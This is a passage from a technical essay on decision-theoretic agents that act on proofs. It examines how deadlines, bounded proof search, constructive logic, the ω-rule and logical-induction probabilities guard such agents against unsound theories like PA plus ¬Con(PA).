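Much recent work on successors uses probabilities. *Seeking Collaborators* describes the general problem as finding properties that "tile", meaning that if an agent and its successor both have them, no self-modification will remove them. It connects this with the question of when one intelligence can trust another. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* builds on a 2025 theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, which assumes, in effect, that the agent can count on its later self to choose the best action. The new argument allows for an error in this assumption. If the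 error is at most ε, the agent can expect to gain at most ε by modifying itself. The incentive to self-modify disappears over time only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, across all the situations it might face.

Demski is currently studying when one Garrabrant inductor should trust another, according to *Abram Demski*, a page of the research program MATS. A Garrabrant inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them over time. In this project, one inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the other represents progress in AI.

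Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that self-modifying programs should have to supply a proof with each modification, which would make it possible to prove properties of the whole system. This requirement avoids the Löbian obstacle as long as the proofs are directly about the modified program's behavior. But Löb's theorem applies if a modification replaces the proof checker with one for the same theory and the proof has to show that whatever the new checker accepts is true.

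## Ways of acting that need weaker assumptions

An agent that acts on a proof that a machine eventually pays needs its theory T to be Σ1-sound. Instead of assuming more about T, one can change what the agent accepts as a reason to act. These changes differ in how much they protect the agent and in how many real payoffs it gives up.

### Deadlines

Suppose the agent starts a machine only if, for some number N written out in digits, T proves "if A()=2, the machine pays within N steps". Then the machine will pay as long as T is consistent. If such a proof exists, the agent starts the machine, so "A()=2" is a true Σ1 sentence and T proves it. T therefore proves that the machine pays within N steps. If that were false, T could also disprove it by tracing those N steps, so T would be inconsistent.

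Even an agent that reasons in PA plus ¬Con(PA) now turns down the search machine and keeps its 5. The method also works for repeated payments if a simple formula gives the deadlines, because a claim such as "For every round r, the machine pays for round r within 2^r steps" is then a Π1 sentence, and a consistent theory proves no false Π1 sentences.

An idealized agent whose oracle can determine whether a suitable N exists loses nothing here by requiring a deadline. If a machine pays at step n, T can prove this by tracing the run, so n is a suitable deadline. An agent that has to find its own proofs can lose a lot, because T may have a short proof that a machine pays but no short proof that it pays by any particular step.

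For a real example from number theory, suppose a machine checks x = 2, 3, 4 and so on, and pays 10 at the first x for which the number of primes up to x exceeds the logarithmic integral li(x), which is an estimate of that number. The estimate is too high for every x that anyone has checked, but John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low for infinitely many x, so the machine eventually pays. His proof gave no bound N on when that happens. In 1955, Stanley Skewes gave the first bound that didn't depend on the unproved Riemann hypothesis, and it had far too many digits to write out. An agent that knew Littlewood's proof but insisted on a deadline would have taken the 5.

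The agent could describe N instead of writing it out, but a description is safe only if a computer working out its value would really finish, which is again a Σ1 claim. Ack(10,10) is a useful description, because the Ackermann function grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials and, for some machines, T easily proves that they pay within that many steps. But PA plus ¬Con(PA) also proves that the description "the first step at which the search machine pays" picks out exactly one number. An auditor could approve a few notations, such as exponentials and the Ackermann function, and would then not have to trust T on any other claim of this kind.

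### Limits on the agent's search

A limit on how long the agent looks for proofs is a different thing from a limit on how long it waits for its money. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, a forum post from 2012, proposes a rule of the former kind. Slepnev's agent has to find the highest of several payoffs. If payoffs can be arbitrary real numbers, this may be impossible even with an oracle, because no general procedure decides whether two real numbers are equal. The post therefore replaces exact payoffs with lower bounds:

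1. For a fixed time t, list proofs of statements of the form A()=a → U()≥u, where u is a fraction.
2. Take the action a that comes with the highest u found.

In Newcomb's problem, a long enough search finds the proof that taking only the second box pays at least 1,000,000, so the highest bound on the agent's list is at least that large. The agent takes the action with the highest bound, which makes the premise of the theorem that gives the bound true. If T is sound, the agent gets at least 1,000,000, and it can only get that much by taking the second box alone.

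The rule works without a chicken step. A spurious proof that action 1 pays at least 0 is harmless because the agent also has a better lower bound for action 1. A spurious proof that action 2 pays at least a billion would make the agent take action 2, which would make the theorem false, so a sound theory can't contain such a proof. A commenter suggested also using upper bounds and waiting until the ranges for the two actions no longer overlap. The post's author replied that this brings back the original problem. A sound theory might quickly prove A()≠1 and derive that action 1 pays exactly 0, and the agent would then take both boxes and get 1,000.

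The post assumes that T is sound, but consistency is enough for Newcomb's problem. The agent stops after time t, so the world program finishes too, and T can prove the true payoff by tracing the run. If T is consistent, it therefore proves no false bound for the action taken. Consistency may not be enough when the world program might never finish. If T is PA plus ¬Con(PA), the proof of A()=2 → U()≥10 for the search machine takes only a few lines, so the agent finds it in time and starts the machine. Σ1-soundness rules this out. Changing t prevents it only if t is so short that the agent finds hardly any proofs.

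The agent also has to pick t without knowing how long the useful proofs are. If t is too small, it acts on whatever bounds it has found.

### Löb's theorem for short proofs

Much of what earlier agents did well or badly came from Löb's theorem, which is about proofs of any length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) showed that agents with a limited proof search still have both the benefits and the problems.

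□ₖφ means that φ has a proof in T of at most k characters. FairBotₖ is FairBot with its search limited to proofs of at most k characters. For large k, two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate with each other, even though one expects both searches to run out and both players to defect, because each seems to be waiting for the other. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

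The theorem behind this concerns a statement p(k) with a parameter k, such as "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ". If T proves that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k, and the limit f(k) grows fast enough, then T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. How fast f(k) must grow depends on how the length of a proof compares with the length of a second proof that the first one exists. Critch estimates that in a practical proof system the second length is proportional to the first, in which case f(k) only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k.

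The argument follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem while keeping count of characters. Choose a limit g(k) that lies well between log k and f(k), and use the diagonal lemma to get a statement ψ(k) that T proves equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". T can then reason:

1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters.
2. A somewhat longer proof shows that this proof exists.
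3. Joining the two gives a proof of p(k). For large k, it has at most f(k) characters.
4. By assumption, p(k) is then true.

Steps 1 to 4 prove ψ(k) for all large k with a single proof of fixed length. Applying this proof to a particular k only requires writing k down, which takes about log k characters in binary. For large k, the resulting proof is shorter than g(k). So ψ(k) has a short proof, and p(k) follows.

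For FairBotₖ, the limit f(k) is k itself, and the assumption restates the program's rule. Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs. If each program cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other does, and searches somewhat longer when the other's code is longer, the two cooperate once their limits are large.

These players require weaker assumptions about T than the original FairBot. If an opponent halts and defects, T can prove that it defects, so a consistent T has no proof that it cooperates. This protection depends on the opponent halting, not on the limit on FairBotₖ's own search. Suppose T is PA plus ¬Con(PA), and the opponent searches for a contradiction in PA and cooperates if it finds one. T has a short proof that this opponent cooperates, so FairBotₖ finds the proof and cooperates, even though the opponent never halts.

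The Löbian obstacle also remains. For any single k and φ, T proves "if φ has a proof of at most k characters, then φ". The proof can work by checking every string of up to k characters, but it is then vastly longer than k. An agent would want one short argument that covers its copy for every k, and by Critch's theorem, T has such an argument only if p(k) is provable anyway for all large k.

### Constructive logic

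An agent could also require a proof of "some number has property P" to identify the number. Heyting arithmetic (HA) comes close to guaranteeing this. It has the same axioms as PA but a weaker logic, which does not assume "φ or not φ" for every sentence φ. HA has the existence property, meaning that if it proves "some number has property P", it also proves "n has property P" for some ordinary number n.

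Any consistent theory that contains HA and has this property is Σ1-sound. Suppose the theory proves "some number passes this check". Then it proves "n passes" for some ordinary n. If n failed the check, the theory would also prove "n fails" and so be inconsistent. So n passes, and the Σ1 sentence is true.

The existence property depends on a theory's axioms, so intuitionistic logic alone does not guarantee Σ1-soundness. Consider HA with the added axiom "some number codes a proof of 0=1 in PA". This theory is consistent, because PA with the same axiom is consistent and proves everything the theory does. For each ordinary number n, the theory proves that n does not code such a proof. If it had the existence property, it would also prove that some particular n does code one, which would make it inconsistent. It therefore lacks the property, and an agent that uses it starts the search machine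 like any other.

The wording of the false axiom matters in constructive logic, where "not every number fails to code a proof of 0=1" is weaker than "some number codes a proof of 0=1". HA keeps the existence property when only the weaker sentence is added, so the resulting theory has a false axiom but still proves no false claim that a machine pays. In PA the two sentences are equivalent.

HA and PA prove exactly the same Π2 sentences, including the claims that matter most to the agent, "the machine pays" and "the machine pays in every round". Every HA proof is also valid in PA. For the other direction, suppose PA proves that for every x there is some y such that x and y together pass a check. Fix x, and let B be the statement "some y passes the check with x".

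1. A translation due to Gödel and Gentzen turns the PA proof into an HA proof of "not not B".
2. In HA, "not φ" is short for "φ implies 0=1". Harvey Friedman's trick is to replace every atomic formula C in the proof, including 0=1, with "C or B". HA can still prove the result.
3. After the replacement, B is still equivalent to B, and 0=1 has become equivalent to B. So "not not B" has become "if B implies B, then B".
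4. B does imply B, so HA proves B.

An agent that switches from PA to HA therefore accepts the same machines as before. It gains a guarantee that whenever there is a proof that a machine pays, there is also a proof that it pays at a specific step. Finding that step can take as long as running the machine.

Using HA instead of PA can also lower the agent's payoff. In the earlier case where action 2 pays 20 if PA is consistent and 10 if not, PA proves that action 2 has some payoff above 5. HA doesn't prove that action 2 has a payoff, because it would then also have to prove which one, which would settle whether PA is consistent. An agent that acts on proofs of unnamed payoffs therefore gets 20 with PA and only 5 with HA. Using HA doesn't reduce what the auditor has to establish either. PA proves that consistency and the existence property together imply Σ1-soundness, so an argument for both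 has to be at least as strong as an argument for Σ1-soundness.

### The ω-rule

For each number n, PA plus ¬Con(PA) proves that the search machine doesn't pay at step n, yet it also proves that the machine pays at some step. The ω-rule allows one to infer "every number has property P" from the infinitely many premises "0 has P", "1 has P", "2 has P" and so on. Adding this rule makes PA plus ¬Con(PA) inconsistent, because the theory can then also prove that the machine never pays.

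PA with the ω-rule proves every true sentence of arithmetic. It proves the true sentences that a computer can check. If "some number has P" is true, it follows from a true instance, and if "every number has P" is true, the ω-rule derives it from all its instances. Repeating these steps covers sentences with any number of quantifiers. Any false axiom would therefore contradict a theorem, so consistency and soundness are equivalent under the ω-rule, and nonstandard witnesses never arise.

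Each use of the rule has infinitely many premises, so no program can go through them all. No program can list the theorems either, since they are the truths of arithmetic. An agent could use a finite substitute, such as a selector proof of all the premises. But if T has to prove that the selector works, the rule gives the agent roughly what uniform reflection gives, and the agent again needs a reason to trust T.

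### Degrees of belief

So far the agent either accepts a claim or doesn't. It could instead assign probabilities to claims about payoffs and compare expected values. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known way of assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences, including an algorithm that computes them. A logical inductor, also called a Garrabrant inductor, treats each sentence as a share worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 otherwise. Each day it sets a price for each share, which serves as the sentence's probability, while a slow process lists the theorems of a theory such as PA. No trading strategy computable in polynomial time can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount.

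The price of every sentence converges to a limit, which is 1 if PA proves the sentence, 0 if PA refutes it, and strictly between 0 and 1 if PA does neither. In the last case, the limit can't be 0 because a trader could then buy one share when the price falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, and so on, collecting an unlimited number of shares for at most 1 in total. PA never refutes the sentence, so each share might still turn out to be worth 1, and the rule against unlimited profits counts this as a profit.

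"PA is inconsistent" is such a sentence, so the inductor assigns positive limiting probability to the existence of a proof of 0=1 in PA. But PA refutes "n codes a proof of 0=1" for each ordinary number n, so each of these sentences has limiting probability 0. Garrabrant and colleagues attribute this difference to nonstandard numbers, which the theorems given to the inductor never rule out.

Suppose an agent acts on these limiting probabilities and assigns 0.01 to a search machine paying out, though the machine never does. If the prize is 10, the agent values the machine at 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, so it does better than the agent that gave up a certain 5 for the machine. But if the prize is 1,000, it values the machine at 10 and also turns down the 5.

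One can't just require the probability to be negligible. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting probability of a sentence PA doesn't refute is at least a fixed constant times 2^(−κ), where κ is the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence. "PA is inconsistent" is a short sentence, and for any given inductor, a large enough prize outweighs the low probability that it is true. Conditioning on Con(PA) gives a new logical inductor for PA plus Con(PA), which assigns limiting probability 0 to the search machine paying. But it still assigns positive probability to payment by a machine that looks for a contradiction in PA plus Con(PA).

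The inductor handles claims about payoffs well when they include a deadline. For any computable function f, it learns to give "the search machine pays within f(n) steps" a probability close to 0 by day n. It also often gives a real payoff high probability long before anyone could prove it. If a fast program lists machines that all halt, the inductor learns to assign, by day n, a high probability that the nth machine halts, however long that machine actually runs. These guarantees hold only eventually, and the theorems put no useful limit on how long the learning takes.

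### Gaifman's condition

The 0.1 comes from a mismatch between the probability of "some number has property P" and the probabilities of its instances. Haim Gaifman's condition, from 1964, forbids the mismatch:

P(some x has ψ) = the limit, as n grows, of P(ψ(0) or ψ(1) or … or ψ(n)).

For every n, PA proves that no number from 0 to n codes a proof of 0=1, so all the probabilities on the right are 0 for the search machine. An agent whose beliefs satisfy the condition therefore values the machine at 0, whatever the prize.

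The condition is natural if every object has a name. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that it follows automatically if we consider only models in which every element has a name. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) shows that the condition holds exactly when the models that satisfy some existence claim without a named witness have total probability 0.

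In pure arithmetic, though, the condition leaves no room for uncertainty. Let P assign probability 1 to every theorem of PA, and let the probabilities of two sentences add up whenever PA proves that they can't both be true. If P also satisfies Gaifman's condition, it assigns 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. The proof goes up through the quantifiers:

- PA proves every true sentence that a computer can check in bounded time and refutes every false one, so P gives these 1 and 0.
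- If P is right about a sentence, it is right about the negation, because the two probabilities add up to 1.
- Suppose P is right about ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on. If "some x has ψ" is true, then ψ(n) is true for some ordinary n and has probability 1. The disjunction up to n then has probability 1 too, and so does the existence claim. If "some x has ψ" is false, every instance has probability 0. A disjunction of finitely many of them has probability 0, so the limit is 0.
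- "Every x has ψ" is the negation of "some x lacks ψ", so P is right about it as well.

Mercier and colleagues start their version of this induction one level higher, with Σ1 sentences, and rely on the fact that PA proves every true Σ1 sentence. But PA doesn't refute some false ones, such as "the search machine pays", so this first step already requires Gaifman's condition.

So P is just truth. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic defines it, and no program can compute it. It isn't even computable in the limit: no program can output guesses at each probability that converge to the right value, even if we allow that nobody ever knows how close the latest guess is. If such a program existed, a formula could define P as the values its guesses approach.

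Limits of this kind exist if Gaifman's condition is dropped, and logical inductors produce them. Mercier and colleagues describe a simpler procedure, which goes through all the sentences in order, accepts each one that is consistent with PA and the sentences accepted so far, and otherwise accepts its negation. Giving every accepted sentence probability 1 satisfies the other two requirements, and the result is computable in the limit. Mercier and colleagues don't think this is good enough for practical reasoning, because nobody can tell at any finite stage whether the current guess is near the limit.

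### Asking for less than Gaifman's condition

Perhaps the agent only needs the condition for simple sentences. It will value the search machine at 0 if the probability of every true Π1 sentence, such as "the machine never pays", converges to 1. But Will Sawin and Abram Demski found in 2013 that if computable beliefs converge in this way and satisfy some modest coherence requirements, they assign arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some true Π2 sentences. MIRI's *New report* (2014) summarizes their report.

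If every true Π1 sentence has limiting probability 1, then some true Π2 sentence has limiting probability below 0.1. Suppose instead that every true Π2 sentence had limiting probability at least 0.1. If the Π2 sentence "this machine pays in every round" is false, then for some round r the Π1 sentence "the payment for round r never comes" is true and has limiting probability 1. It contradicts the Π2 sentence, which therefore has limiting probability 0. A program could then eventually settle on the right answer for every machine by checking whether the current probability of the Π2 sentence is above 0.05. But no program can do this for all Π2 sentences, even if it may revise each answer any finite number of times. The same argument works for any other positive threshold.

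An agent of this kind ignores the search machine but also turns down some machines that pay in every round. It can't exist if its beliefs must be fully coherent in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable reasoner can be both fully coherent in the limit and certain about every true Π1 sentence, and logical inductors lack that certainty.

### Bets that require a witness

In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) change the bet instead of the beliefs. They object that logical induction does not account for the relation between "some x has P" and its instances, and that its prices depend on the choice of a formal theory.

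Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, for bets on sentences with four or more alternations of quantifiers, no computable scheme can make the value of every share converge to 1 if its sentence is true and 0 if it's false. The obvious scheme, which cuts the quantifiers off at the current day, already fails with two quantifiers. Under this scheme, a share in "for some x, every y has P(x,y)" is worth 1 on day t if some x up to t has P(x,y) for every y up to t. The sentence "some number is at least as large as every number" is false, but it's true of the numbers up to t, for every t, so a share in it would be worth 1 every day.

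In their market, a share is a position in a game. The holder of a share in "some x has P" may exchange it for a share in "one of these numbers has P", for any finite list of numbers the holder chooses. For a share in "every x has P", the opponent chooses the finite list, and the holder must accept a share in "all of these numbers have P" in exchange. This continues until no quantifiers remain, and then a direct check decides whether the share pays 1.

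A share in "the search machine pays" is worthless here, because the holder has to list particular steps and the machine pays at none of them. A share in "the fines eventually stop" is also worthless if they don't stop, because the opponent can point to a later fine for each round the holder lists. Neither conclusion requires any assumptions about T.

The price of a share is now what a trader would pay to play the game, which depends on whether the trader can find a witness as well as on how likely the sentence is to be true. In 1914, a trader who had read Littlewood's proof could be sure that the machine comparing the number of primes with its estimate would pay, but could not name a step as a witness.
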